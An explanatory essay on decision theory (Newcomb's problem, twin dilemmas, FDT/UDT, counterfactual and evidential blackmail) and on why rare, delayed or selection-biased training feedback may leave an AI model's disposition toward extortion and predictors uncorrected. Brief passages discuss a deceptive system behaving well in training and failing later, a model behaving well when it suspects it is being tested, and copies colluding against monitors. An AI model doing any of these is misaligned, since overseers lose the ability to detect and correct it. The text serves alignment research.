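# Sparse and Delayed Feedback on Newcomb-like and Extortion Situations in AI Training

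## Background: the decision problems and the theories they separate

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose between options, given its preferences and its uncertainty about the world. Most decision theorists accept that a rational agent picks the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the act's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. They disagree about which probabilities to use. The disagreement makes no difference to most choices, but it matters in a small family of problems where somebody has predicted the agent's choice or another agent reasons in the same way.

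These problems matter for AI safety because AI systems learn how to make choices through training, rather than having developers write those choices by hand. If such problems are very rare in training, carry high stakes and leave little evidence of their outcomes, a bad way of handling them may persist until an important case arises. However, AI systems may face these problems far more often than people do. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, point out that other agents can duplicate or inspect a system's source code or its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), whereas humans rarely meet exact copies of themselves.

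### Newcomb's problem

The best-known of these problems is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). Before leaving, a predictor who has been right in 99 per cent of earlier cases put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box.

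| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act that has the best expected outcome given the evidence that she has done it. If she learns that she has taken one box, she can be 99 per cent confident that it was full, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she learns that she has taken both, that box was probably empty, and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. A follower of EDT therefore takes one box.

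Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that one should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. The agent's choice cannot alter the contents of box B. If *p* is the probability that box B is full, one-boxing yields $1,000,000 × *p* on average, and two-boxing yields $1,000 more whatever *p* is. A follower of CDT therefore takes both boxes and usually receives $1,000.

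Defenders of CDT concede that two-boxers end up poorer, but reply that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, answer that the predictor responds only to the act she expects, not to how the agent reasons, so anyone who predictably takes one box gets the money.

Evidential decision theory favours one-boxing even when the predictor is far from perfect. If the predictor's accuracy is *r*, the theory's expected payoffs are $1,000,000 × *r* for one box and $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × *r* for two, so one-boxing has the higher payoff when *r* exceeds 50.05 per cent. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives a less exotic example, in which an AI system deals with its own programmers, who know its inner workings and can predict with 90 per cent accuracy whether it will cooperate with them.

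### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The players can be two identical deterministic agents that each know the other is identical and have no way to communicate.

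A follower of CDT reasons that her choice has no effect on her twin's. If the twin cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating yields 2*p* and defecting yields 2*p* + 1, so she defects. The twin does the same, and each gets 1. A follower of EDT treats her own choice as evidence about the twin's. Cooperating is a sign that both cooperate, which is worth 2, and defecting is a sign that both defect, which is worth 1, so she cooperates. Here too, the match need not be perfect. If the other player matches her choice 90 per cent of the time, the evidential value of cooperating is 1.8 and that of defecting is 1.2. She defects only if the match falls below 75 per cent.

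The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma against a twin is a Newcomb problem, with the twin's move in place of the contents of the opaque box. The case is far-fetched for people but fairly mundane for software, since a company can run many instances of a model from the same weights.

### Functional and updateless decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a third rule, functional decision theory (FDT). An agent following FDT treats her choice as the output of a decision procedure, much as 7,336 is a calculator's output for 6,288 + 1,048. Any other working calculator gives the same answer, though neither affects the other. In the same way, a twin who runs the agent's procedure, or a predictor with an accurate model of it, will reach the same output as the agent. She therefore asks which output would be best if it occurred everywhere the procedure is run or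 predicted. In Newcomb's problem, this gives the same expected values as EDT, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so she takes one box. Against a twin, she cooperates.

FDT and EDT part where an act correlates with something for no better reason than a common cause. The classic illustration is an imaginary lesion that makes people like smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. On the textbook reading a follower of EDT refrains, because smoking would be bad news about the lesion. A follower of CDT or FDT smokes, since the cancer responds neither to the act nor to any prediction of it. (Yudkowsky and Soares themselves consider the example contrived, because the agent has to be ignorant of her own desires.)

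Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, predates FDT. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) describes FDT as a generalisation of UDT. Soares and Fallenstein identify two ideas in UDT. The first is to treat the choice as the output of an algorithm, as above. The second is to choose a whole policy, meaning a rule that assigns an act to every possible observation, and to stick to it whatever is observed. FDT and UDT can count as one position here, on which an agent chooses as if settling the output of its decision procedure, or its whole policy, wherever anyone runs or predicts it.

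The second idea is easiest to see when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent will take only box B on seeing it full. Suppose the agent sees that box B is full. Taking both boxes gives $1,001,000 and taking only box B gives $1,000,000, so followers of CDT and EDT take both. But the predictor usually foresees this, so they seldom see a full box. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that such agents win $11,000 on average, against $990,010 for an agent that would leave the extra $1,000 behind. The first two figures are payoffs within the case, which measure how an act turns out once the situation has arisen. The two averages measure the value of a policy, which is how a disposition turns out on average, counting the situations it brings about or prevents.

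| | CDT | EDT | FDT and UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | both boxes | one box | one box |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Transparent boxes, million visible | both boxes | both boxes | one box |

Not everyone accepts the right-hand column. *On Functional Decision Theory* defends taking both boxes as the rational choice because it guarantees an extra $1,000, even though almost everyone who takes one box leaves with $1 million. According to *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, many people in the rationality community (an online circle with a strong interest in reasoning and AI) take FDT very seriously, while academic decision theorists do not. The theory is also unfinished. An agent following it has to work out what would be true if a procedure gave an output that it does not in fact give, which is a bit like asking what would follow if 6,288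 + 1,048 did not equal 7,336. MacDermott and colleagues note that nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how an agent would discover from observation and experiment what depends on a procedure's output.

### One-shot threats and acausal dealings

A one-shot threat is a demand backed by a harm, made once by a party the target does not expect to face again. For example, a stranger steals a firm's files, demands money for not publishing them and will disappear either way. Once the demand has been made, and assuming the stranger would keep to it, paying is the better act whenever the payment is less than the harm, and followers of CDT and EDT will normally pay. The argument for refusing is that a threatener who expects a refusal has less reason to make the threat. Where the same parties meet repeatedly, this is an ordinary causal consideration, because refusing today discourages the next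 demand. In a single encounter there is no next demand to discourage, so the argument depends only on the link between the target's disposition and the threatener's earlier prediction of it. Followers of FDT or UDT give weight to this link and refuse if the prediction is accurate enough, as in the blackmail problems that Yudkowsky and Soares analyse. If the stranger sends the same demand to everybody, regardless of who is likely to pay, there is no such link and the theories agree again.

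Acausal dealing means acting for the benefit of an agent you cannot affect or observe, because you expect it to reason the same way about you. The twin prisoner's dilemma is a small instance, and in larger ones the agents need not share an origin. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two species that develop the same theory of decision independently, as humans and aliens might both discover arithmetic. If each could easily provide something the other values, each might do so because the other reasons the same way. A follower of CDT sees giving as a pure loss, since her gift causes nothing in return. A follower of EDT may give if she takes her own generosity as evidence of the other's. A follower of FDT requires more than a correlation, because the other's choice must depend on the same procedure as hers or on a model of it. Neither party finds out whether the other did its part in any of these cases.

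### How a language model comes by its dispositions

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) at each point. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the token that came next in the text more probable. The model thereby learns how people write about many subjects, including ransom demands and Newcomb's problem.

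In the second stage, developers make this general imitator useful, largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as repairing a program, and each complete attempt is called an episode. A grader (an automatic test, another model or a person) gives the episode a score, called the reward. Policy gradient methods, a common family, then make the actions the model sampled more likely if they earned more than average and less likely if they earned less. These adjustments are based on what the model did in those episodes, as far as the grader could judge it at the time. When training ends, developers usually freeze the weights and run many copies.

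At that point the model has a disposition, meaning what it would do in a given kind of situation, even for situations it has never met. The weights determine a probability for every possible reply to every possible prompt, so a model that has never received a ransom demand already has some tendency to pay or refuse. MacDermott and colleagues capture the difference between a disposition and a decision by representing an agent's decision rule separately from its decision.

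A disposition can have consequences even if the agent rarely or never acts on it. With transparent boxes, an agent disposed to take both when it sees the million gets to do so only about once in a hundred times, yet the disposition costs it some $979,000 on average. With an infallible predictor, it would never get to do so and would still lose the million. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a related trap in an ordinary choice, where an agent can take a $5 or a $10 bill and wrongly concludes that taking the $10 would leave it with nothing. It takes the $5 and may never receive the evidence that would correct the mistake. Soares and Fallenstein conclude more generally that good performance under test conditions is not sufficient for high confidence in a system. They cite an evolutionary algorithm whose task was to produce an oscillating circuit. It would have done so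 on a simulated circuit board, but on real hardware it turned the tracks of its motherboard into a makeshift radio and picked up signals from nearby computers.

### Where the theories agree

Everyday decisions look quite different from all this. Yudkowsky and Soares state the condition under which the three theories coincide: everything that correlates with the act does so because the act causes it, with the agent's own decision procedure as the only permitted exception. In that case

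E[V | a] = E[V | do(a)] = E[V | do(FDT = a)],

where V is the value of the outcome and *a* the act. The first term is the expected value on learning that the agent has done *a* (EDT), the second the expected value if one sets the act to *a* and changes only its effects (CDT), and the third the same with the output of the decision procedure set to *a* (FDT).

Suppose an AI coding assistant can test a program before handing it over. Programs work 95 per cent of the time after a test and 80 per cent of the time without one, and the difference comes entirely from faults that testing reveals. Agents following EDT, CDT and FDT all compare 95 with 80. The CDT agent does so because the test causes the improvement, and the FDT agent because its decision procedure affects the outcome only through the choice to test. All three run the test if a gain of 15 percentage points is worth the effort.

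Two kinds of everyday case look like exceptions. Common causes produce many correlations, as in the smoking example. Defenders of EDT reply that an agent usually knows her own motives, and that once she has noticed her craving, she learns nothing more about the lesion from smoking (the "tickle defence"). People also often predict one another, as lenders and employers do. But they tend to meet again, or to talk to others who will, so breaking a promise has bad effects and a follower of CDT also has reason to keep it.

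Philosophers have run into the same difficulty. Horwich (1985), in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, argues that intuitions about familiar decisions cannot settle the issue between CDT and EDT. In training, a grader who rewards working programs will reinforce testing equally in models whose choices fit CDT, EDT or FDT. However many such episodes there are, they can make a model better at programming without favouring one-boxing over two-boxing.

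## What feedback needs in order to correct a disposition

Everyday training episodes do not favour one decision theory over another, so any correction of a bad disposition would normally have to come from the unusual cases. Those cases may produce too little feedback, and it may come too late.

### The argument step by step

1. Situations in which the decision theories recommend different acts are rare in training.
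2. When such a situation does occur, its outcome often comes late, or nobody observes it.
3. A single case can be decisive, because the stakes are very high or the result is irreversible.
4. Nothing else corrects the disposition, neither training on other tasks nor the system's own reasoning.
5. A bad disposition may therefore survive until the case that matters.

Soares and Fallenstein made parts of this argument a decade ago. They warn that a very capable system could make a poor decision at a critical moment, with catastrophic results, and that it may meet situations its programmers have neither experienced nor imagined. They do not trust tests alone, so they want developers to have a theoretical reason to expect good decisions. However, they think Newcomb-like problems arise readily wherever others know something about how an agent decides.

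In a funding proposal on the research-funding site Manifund, Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Chi Nguyen say they think important acausal interactions might happen early, while AI systems are still bad at decision theory. They also expect path dependence, because an agent inclined towards CDT that can influence its successors will want them to share that inclination. It may persuade people too, since most have no settled view. An early mistake could then outlast the conditions that produced it. The proposal makes these points briefly and offers little evidence for them. It also describes a different failure from the one in the numbered argument. The three researchers believe that most multi-agent reinforcement learning pushes towards CDT, which would mean that feedback is plentiful but favours the wrong disposition.

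The conclusion is only that a bad disposition may survive. Critics can argue that these cases may not be rare for systems that run in millions of copies, or that a capable system could correct a bad disposition by reasoning, without feedback.

### Four conditions

Corrective feedback is a training signal that reaches the disposition in question and pushes it towards the intended behaviour. Four things have to happen for a signal to do this:

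- Occurrence: the case arises in training, or in use that developers feed back into training.
- Observation: whoever sets the reward finds out how the case ended.
- Credit: the reward acts on the tendency that produced the result.
- Timing: all of this happens before the decisive case.

Suppose an AI system that looks after a firm's servers receives a ransom demand for stolen files and pays $50,000. If the grader scores the episode that evening and the thief publishes the files six months later, the score doesn't reflect the publication. If the thief keeps his word, the grader may correctly record that paying prevented a larger loss, and training makes paying more likely. But the thief may have picked this firm because he expected its system to pay. In that case the disposition to pay led to the demand, and comparing paying with refusing after the demand has arrived leaves out that effect.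 On days with no demand, the system neither pays nor refuses, so a policy gradient method has no act to make more or less likely. If the demand comes after developers have frozen the weights, any correction has to wait for the next round of training, and every copy keeps the same disposition until then.

| Condition | One-shot threats | Predictors | Acausal dealings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Rare, and rarer against a system known to refuse | Rare, unless developers construct the cases | Unknown, because nobody can tell when one has taken place |
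| Observation | Partial: payments and harms may be visible, but threats that never came are not | Usually good, once the box is open | Fails: neither party learns what the other did |
| Credit | Partial: the reward reflects the payoff within the case | Depends on whether the prediction follows the single act or the general tendency | Fails: there is no outcome to credit |
| Timing | Fails if the first serious threat comes after training | Fails if the first important predictor comes after training | Fails at any date |

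Rarity does not matter for acausal dealings, because more cases would not yield more feedback. Rarity is the main obstacle with predictors, but developers can remove it by writing more Newcomb problems. More threats would yield more feedback, but that feedback would still not reflect the threats that a firmer disposition would have prevented.

### How rarity weakens the signal

Suppose, for illustration, that a certain kind of threat occurs once in 10 million episodes. The probability that a million training episodes contain no such threat is (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 90 per cent. Developers would need about 30 million episodes to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

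Developers typically evaluate language models on hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). At the assumed rate, about 100 of every billion queries would contain a threat and bring into play a disposition that training never affected. The developer can use those cases to correct the disposition only by finding them, judging them and training on them.

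Even when the case does arise in training, the push can be tiny. Let *f* be the fraction of episodes that contain the threat, *p* the probability that the model pays, and *D* the reward for paying minus the reward for refusing. In the simplest model a single number θ, the log-odds of paying, controls the choice, so that p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The average effect of a policy gradient update on θ is then proportional to

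*f* × *p*(1 − *p*) × *D*.

The factor *f* appears because the policy gradient averages over the situations the model actually encounters, as *Variance-Optimal State Resampling for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) reflects how often the model tries both options. It is 0.25 when the model pays half the time, 0.0099 when it pays 99 times in 100, and 0.000999 when it pays 999 times in 1,000. A disposition held at *p* = 0.999 therefore gets about 1/250 of the push it would get at 0.5. For the same difference in reward, a routine choice that comes up in one episode in ten, and that the model makes either way with equal probability, gets about 250 million times as much push as that disposition.

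If a model pays with probability 0.999, there is about a 90 per cent chance that it will pay in response to all 100 threats in the billion episodes, and training will then give no information about what refusing would have earned. *Variance-Optimal State Resampling* addresses a related fault in GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which scores several attempts at the same task against one another. If every attempt earns the same reward, none scores above the average and the model learns nothing. The paper proposes restarting episodes more often from situations that the model visits frequently and whose results vary most. This makes sense for mathematics problems, but it would draw training away from a rare threat to which the model nearly always responds in the same way.

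Noise is a further problem when rewards are rare. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) proves that if an episode earns reward only when an event of probability ε happens, the signal-to-noise ratio of a single episode's gradient is at most √ε, which is about 0.0003 for a one-in-10-million event. Averaging over *n* episodes improves the ratio by a factor of √*n*, so the signal matches the noise only after about 10 million episodes at best. *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) had already warned that conventional methods are likely to learn slowly if rare, significant events occur at their natural rate.

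These calculations treat the choice as if it had its own parameter. In a neural network, the same weights affect behavior in many kinds of situations, so training on other tasks will also shift the probability of paying, in a direction that is hard to predict.

Psychologists have found a comparable effect in people. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) asked 100 students to choose between gambles. Half of the students read the odds. The others could draw sample payoffs from each gamble as often as they liked before choosing one to play for real money. In one problem the options were a 2.5 per cent chance of 32 points and a 25 per cent chance of 3 points. The first gamble is worth slightly more on average (0.8 points against 0.75), and 64 per cent of the students who had read the odds chose it, compared with 12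 per cent of those who had sampled. The median number of draws across the problems was 15. In another problem, where one gamble offered a 10 per cent chance of 32 points, 18 of the 25 students who sampled never saw the 32.

Hertwig and colleagues concluded that people who learn from experience choose as if they gave rare events too little weight. Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, reanalysed the data and offered a simpler explanation, that most of the students had drawn too few samples. If 100 people each draw eight times from the 2.5 per cent gamble, about 82 of them will see only zeros. In Fox and Hadar's replication with 46 students, the odds people reported closely matched the samples they had drawn. If Fox and Hadar are right, the finding applies more readily to machine learning, because it depends on small samples and requires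 no quirk of human psychology. But a language model also learns from the descriptions in its pretraining text, and the students who read a description did not neglect the rare outcome.

### When high stakes make up for rarity

The reward difference *D* could in principle offset the other factors. If the penalty for mishandling a ransom demand were 10 million times the penalty for a routine mistake, a frequency of one in 10 million would not weaken the average push. This requires the reward to scale with the stakes, but graders often use a fixed scale. Under a pass-or-fail reward, a program with a trivial bug and a payment that bankrupts the firm both score zero.

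A developer could scale up the penalty to offset the rarity of the case, but the offset would hold only on average over many training runs. In a run of a million episodes, the case would fail to appear nine times in ten, and the penalty would have no effect. In the remaining runs, it would cause one very large update to the weights. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes how modern algorithms control high variance and unstable updates, including with trust-region and proximal methods, which restrict how far the policy can move in one step. By design, these methods would reduce the effect of such a large update.

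People seem to adjust partially for how extreme a rare outcome is. In the experiment in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, participants neglected rare outcomes less when those outcomes were also extreme, but rarity had a considerably larger effect than extremity.

### Good averages and rare failures

Excellent average performance does not rule out serious failures in rare cases. A model whose average score is within 0.001 of perfect, on a scale from 0 to 1, could still fail every time in any class of cases that makes up less than a thousandth of the total. If threats made up one in 10 million cases and the model mishandled all of them, its average would fall by 0.0000001.

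Training feedback can miss a rare failure even when the questions in training and deployment come from the same pool. Suppose developers train a model on *N* questions and then use it to answer 10*N* more, and it has a 1/(10*N*) probability of giving a catastrophic answer to each question. It will get through training without a catastrophe about 90 per cent of the time, and the chance of at least one catastrophe in deployment is about 63 per cent. A deceptive system might adopt this policy to pass training and do harm later. An accidental flaw of the same frequency would be just as hard to detect.

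Testing has the same limit. Kohli and colleagues (2018) studied systems for settings such as autonomous driving and found that random testing can miss failures entirely, sometimes even when it uses as much computing power as training did. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* adds that billions of samples may contain no example of a sufficiently rare failure.

Forecasting can use small tests to estimate risk at a larger scale. Jones and colleagues estimated the chance that a query would produce a harmful answer, either by having the model answer it many times or by using the model's own probabilities. They found that the highest of these chances grow predictably with the number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes that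 the test queries come from the same distribution as those in deployment, and it extrapolates from the ten riskiest queries in the test. It therefore suits variations on a known danger, such as requests for a chemical recipe, but it could forecast little about extortion from a test set that contained none.

Whether any of this matters depends on how much harm a single mistake can do. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, distinguish low-stakes settings, where no single action is catastrophic and the goal is good average performance, from high-stakes settings, where developers have to avoid the worst failures. *Low-stakes alignment*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, explains why low stakes make the problem easier. If a few bad decisions do little harm, developers can let the system make them, collect the data and retrain it.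 Its behaviour will adapt to whatever situations come up, so nobody has to anticipate the tricky ones.

Christiano's aim is for the system's total result to fall short of an aligned model's by no more than a constant times ρ*k*√*T*, where *T* is the number of decisions, ρ is the largest difference that any one decision can make, and *k* is the delay, counted in decisions, before developers can train the system on the latest data. With 10 billion decisions, a delay of 1,000 and a constant of 1, the permitted shortfall is 100 million ρ, or 1 per cent of ρ per decision. This is reassuring if the most harm a decision can do is to spoil a program. But if a single decision could do as much harm as all the others combined, the permitted shortfall exceeds everything at stake, so the bound offers no protection.

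Low-stakes reasoning thus answers the argument when cases are small and repeated and developers can see the results. A system that faces many petty extortion attempts can get some of them wrong without serious harm. The reasoning does not cover the single decisive case in the third premise, or cases without observable outcomes. Christiano acknowledges that the value of a decision may depend on facts that nobody learns until years later, and proposes to settle for a system that does as well as an aligned one in expectation. The mathematical guarantee also holds only for a simple class of problems, those with convex losses. He expects something similar for neural networks on informal grounds.

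### Making rare cases common

Developers can simulate rare cases instead of waiting for them to occur. Frank and colleagues assume access to a simulator in which they can raise the probability of a rare event. They then correct for the change by importance sampling, which multiplies each result by the event's true probability divided by its artificial one. If a simulator raises the frequency of a threat from one in 10 million to one in 100, each result from a threat counts for 1/100,000 as much. The average update to the model stays the same, but the noise falls sharply. *FIRE* (2022) applies the idea to server failures in edge computing, where services run on machines close to their users. A developer who only wants the model to handle threats properly could leave out the correction and train on them as if they were common.

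Frank and colleagues study events that occur independently of what the agent does, such as power cuts, but the threats and predictions considered here depend on the agent's disposition. A simulator that sends ransom demands at a fixed rate will teach the model only which response has the higher payoff once a demand has arrived. To teach it the value of the whole policy, the simulator would also have to send fewer demands to models that refuse.

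Other methods change what the algorithm optimises. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to attempts that earn unusually high rewards, so the model learns more from one lucky success. This helps only if the model sometimes tries the better act. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) trains a policy to limit its average loss in the worst cases. Because such cases are rare, it estimates the far tail from outcomes beyond a chosen threshold. The method was tested on financial hedging with rare, extreme market movements. A market crash is a larger version of an ordinary bad day, but the data may contain no milder version of an extortion attempt by someone who has read the system's weights.

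Ecoffet and André (2021), in *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events*, study an agent that has to choose a partner to cooperate with when most candidates are not interested. Policy gradient methods struggled as suitable partners became rarer, but an evolution strategy, which compares complete policies by their results, was unaffected. Comparing complete policies could also help with threats, because each policy's total reward would reflect the demands it provoked. For a large language model, however, this would take a lot of compute. If relevant cases came up once in 10 million episodes, developers would have to run each candidate policy for tens of millions of episodes to see a difference.

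The more common remedy is adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make the model fail and train it on them. The Alignment Research Center notes that this can miss failures because users may try things the developers did not think of, or search harder than they did, and because a capable system may behave well whenever it suspects that it is in training. The Center would like to estimate the probability of catastrophe without finding a single example. If a catastrophe required 20 independent internal features to be active at once, each with a probability of 1 in 100, its probability would be 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too low to detect by sampling. In the Center's experiments so far, its estimation methods have not beaten importance sampling. They also need a detector for catastrophic acts, which the Center does not yet know how to build.

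### Correct by whose standard?

Philosophers disagree about which decisions involving threats or predictors are bad, which would also complicate any detector for bad ones. Soares and Fallenstein, who reject CDT, describe it as the modern academic standard and report that many decision theorists think it rational to defect even against a perfect copy of oneself. Someone who agrees with those theorists could say that training has not failed if the model still takes both boxes, and that calling a change a "correction" assumes the answer to an open question.

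The argument doesn't require an agreed decision theory, only that training may produce something other than what the developers intend. Suppose one company wants its system never to pay a ransom, while another wants its system to pay whenever that costs less than the harm. They cannot both be right, but training may leave either company with a system it didn't want. A company that accepts CDT could have the same problem if its model had picked up a tendency to one-box from internet text. Cooper, Oesterheld and Nguyen say that their concerns apply to many decision theories. They also suggest that AI companies might deliberately train systems towards CDT to make them easier to control. A company might do this so that one copy of a model could monitor another without the two cooperating. For that company, a disposition to cooperate with copies would be dangerous.

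The three researchers expect, however, that AI companies by default will not think much about decision theory. A company that has never considered whether its system should pay ransoms has no intended answer to reward. The argument is weaker in this case, since the company may have been happy with whatever disposition the system ends up with. The company would also have no particular reason to check that disposition before the first serious demand arrived.

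## Threats and extortion: why the feedback that arrives can favour paying

Even if a company wants a system that is unprofitable to extort, training may still push the system towards paying. Refusing helps mostly by deterring demands, and demands that are never made produce no feedback.

### Counterfactual Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein isolate this problem in a case they call Counterfactual Blackmail. An AI system trades on the stock market and has become very rich. A researcher with a reputation for honesty gets hold of its source code, which allows her to predict perfectly what it will do. Events then unfold in four steps:

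1. The researcher writes a virus that would crash the market. The crash would cost the system at least $150 million, and it would cost her at least as much.
2. After its release, the virus lies dormant for a day. Only a transfer of $100 million from the system within 24 hours will stop it.
3. The researcher is very risk-averse, so she releases the virus only if she is quite sure that the system will pay.
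4. If she releases it, she sends the system proof that she has done so, along with her demand.

Once the virus is in place, a system that follows CDT pays, because paying loses $100 million and refusing loses $150 million. The researcher released the virus because she predicted this. She doesn't threaten a system that would refuse, so that system loses nothing.

The payoff within the case therefore favours paying by $50 million, while the value of the policy favours refusing by $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein point out that even CDT gives the second answer if the question comes early enough. Before anyone steals the code, a follower of CDT would choose to build a system that refuses, and an existing system would spend money for the chance to bind itself to refusing. The theory recommends paying only once the demand has arrived. A developer can thus accept CDT and still want a system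 that refuses. (This willingness to bind itself does not extend to Retro Blackmail, a variant in which the researcher copied the code before the system had the chance.)

A system that follows UDT sticks to the best policy whatever it observes, so it refuses to pay even after it sees the virus. Soares and Fallenstein describe such a system as acting as if it cannot tell whether it is really seeing the virus or is only part of the blackmailer's prediction.

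Refusing can be the better policy even without perfect prediction. Let *t* be the probability that a system disposed to pay faces the threat over some period, and *u* the probability for a system disposed to refuse. On average, the payer loses 100*t* million dollars and the refuser loses 150*u* million. Refusing is the better policy when 150*u* < 100*t*, or *u*/*t* < 2/3.

Suppose payers face the threat 10 per cent of the time and refusers 2 per cent of the time, a ratio of 0.2. Payers lose $10 million on average and refusers lose $3 million, so refusing is better. If refusers instead face it 8 per cent of the time, the ratio is 0.8. Payers still lose $10 million, but refusers now lose $12 million, so paying is better. The demand is the same in both cases, and anyone who has already received it saves $50 million by paying.

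The ratio also determines how accurately a blackmailer must predict for refusing to be the better policy. Suppose she tries to threaten only systems that will pay and judges each one correctly with probability *r*. Then *u*/*t* is (1 − *r*)/*r*, which falls below 2/3 once *r* exceeds 60 per cent. For a demand *d* backed by a harm *h*, the condition for refusing becomes *u*/*t* < *d*/*h*, or *r* > *h*/(*h* + *d*). Small demands are therefore hard to refuse on these grounds, which gives an extortionist a reason to keep them small. If a hacker asks for $10,000 and can do $1 million of damage, refusing is the better policy only if he predicts with more than 99 per cent accuracy.

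### What the records leave out

Imagine 1,000 systems that always pay and 1,000 that always refuse, with the threat rates from the first example.

| | Payers | Refusers |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Demands received | 100 | 20 |
| Loss per demand | $100 million | $150 million |
| Total loss | $10 billion | $3 billion |

A grader who scores only the episodes that contain a demand will use the third row, where paying looks better. Those episodes don't show the refusers' advantage, which is that they receive fewer demands.

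More data would fix sparse feedback but not this problem. With 100 times as many systems, the developer would have records of 10,000 payments and 2,000 refusals, but the average losses would still be $100 million and $150 million. The larger sample would only make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion. This is selection bias, because whether a demand enters the sample depends partly on the disposition that the developer wants to assess.

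The effect on a policy gradient method is easy to calculate. Let *p* be the probability that the system pays, and suppose that threateners know *p* and respond to it, so that demands arrive with probability *m*(*p*) = 0.02 + 0.08*p*. In millions of dollars, the average result is

*J*(*p*) = −*m*(*p*) × (150 − 50*p*),

and its slope is

50 × *m*(*p*) − 0.08 × (150 − 50*p*).

The first term is the saving from paying once a demand has come. The second is the cost of attracting more demands. At *p* = 0.5 the saving is 3 and the cost is 10, so the slope is −7 and the system would do better to pay less often. But a policy gradient method treats the frequency of demands as fixed, so its gradient includes only the first term, +3, and training makes paying more likely.

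The error also reinforces itself, because a system that drifts towards paying attracts more demands, and each demand produces another episode in which paying looks right. If the system drifts towards refusing instead, it receives fewer demands, and the little feedback it gets still favours paying.

Comparing the total losses of whole policies would avoid the bias, but this requires some systems that pay and some that refuse, and threateners who can tell them apart. A company that runs many copies of one model has no such comparison group. The grader could instead ignore the outcome and reward every refusal. That would also remove the bias, but the model would then learn the grader's view of when to refuse, including any mistakes in it.

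### Evidential Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein's second case, Evidential Blackmail, shows why a company can't settle the matter by training its system towards whichever of CDT and EDT resists extortion.

The same kind of trading system has invested in a company whose chief executive is the subject of rumours. The system thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would force him to resign and cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, again a perfect predictor with access to the source code, finds out whether there is a scandal. She sends the system a message asking for $100 million if and only if either there is no scandal and she predicts that the system will pay, or there is a scandal and she predicts that it will refuse. She explains this procedure in the message but doesn't reveal which situation has arisen.

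A follower of EDT pays because, given the message, paying means there is no scandal and a loss of $100 million, while refusing means there is a scandal and a loss of $150 million. A follower of CDT refuses because the payment cannot affect whether the scandal happened, so paying would only lose $100 million.

A system that follows CDT refuses to pay, which is a much better policy here than paying. A system disposed to pay receives the message whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6 per cent of the time, and loses $100 million. In the other 0.4 per cent of cases it receives no message and loses $150 million to the scandal. Its average loss is $99.6 million + $0.6 million = $100.2 million. A system disposed to refuse loses only the $0.6 million on average, since refusing does not make scandals more common.

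Soares and Fallenstein constructed this case so that the tickle defence of EDT, which relies on the agent knowing her own motives, would fail. The message depends on the act that the researcher foresees, and knowing why she is inclined to pay does not change that. A system already certain it would refuse would escape the extortion, because it would take the message as proof of a scandal whatever it did. But it could not then work out the value of paying, since EDT would require it to condition on an event it gives zero probability. Yudkowsky and Soares make the related complaint that what an EDT agent does depends on her prior beliefs about what she will do.

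| | CDT | EDT | FDT and UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Blackmail | pay | pay | refuse |
| Evidential Blackmail | refuse | pay | refuse |

A developer who rewards one-boxing in Newcomb's problem may end up with a system that reasons according to EDT, which pays in both the scandal and virus cases. Training the system towards CDT stops it from paying in response to the message about the scandal, but it still pays in the virus case.

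Feedback can mislead in Evidential Blackmail too. About 996 of every thousand systems that pay would receive a message, compared with about four of every thousand that refuse. If the grader scores the total loss in each episode with a message, payments score −$100 million and refusals −$150 million. The grader would have to understand that the refusal did not cause the scandal in order to mark the payment as a waste.

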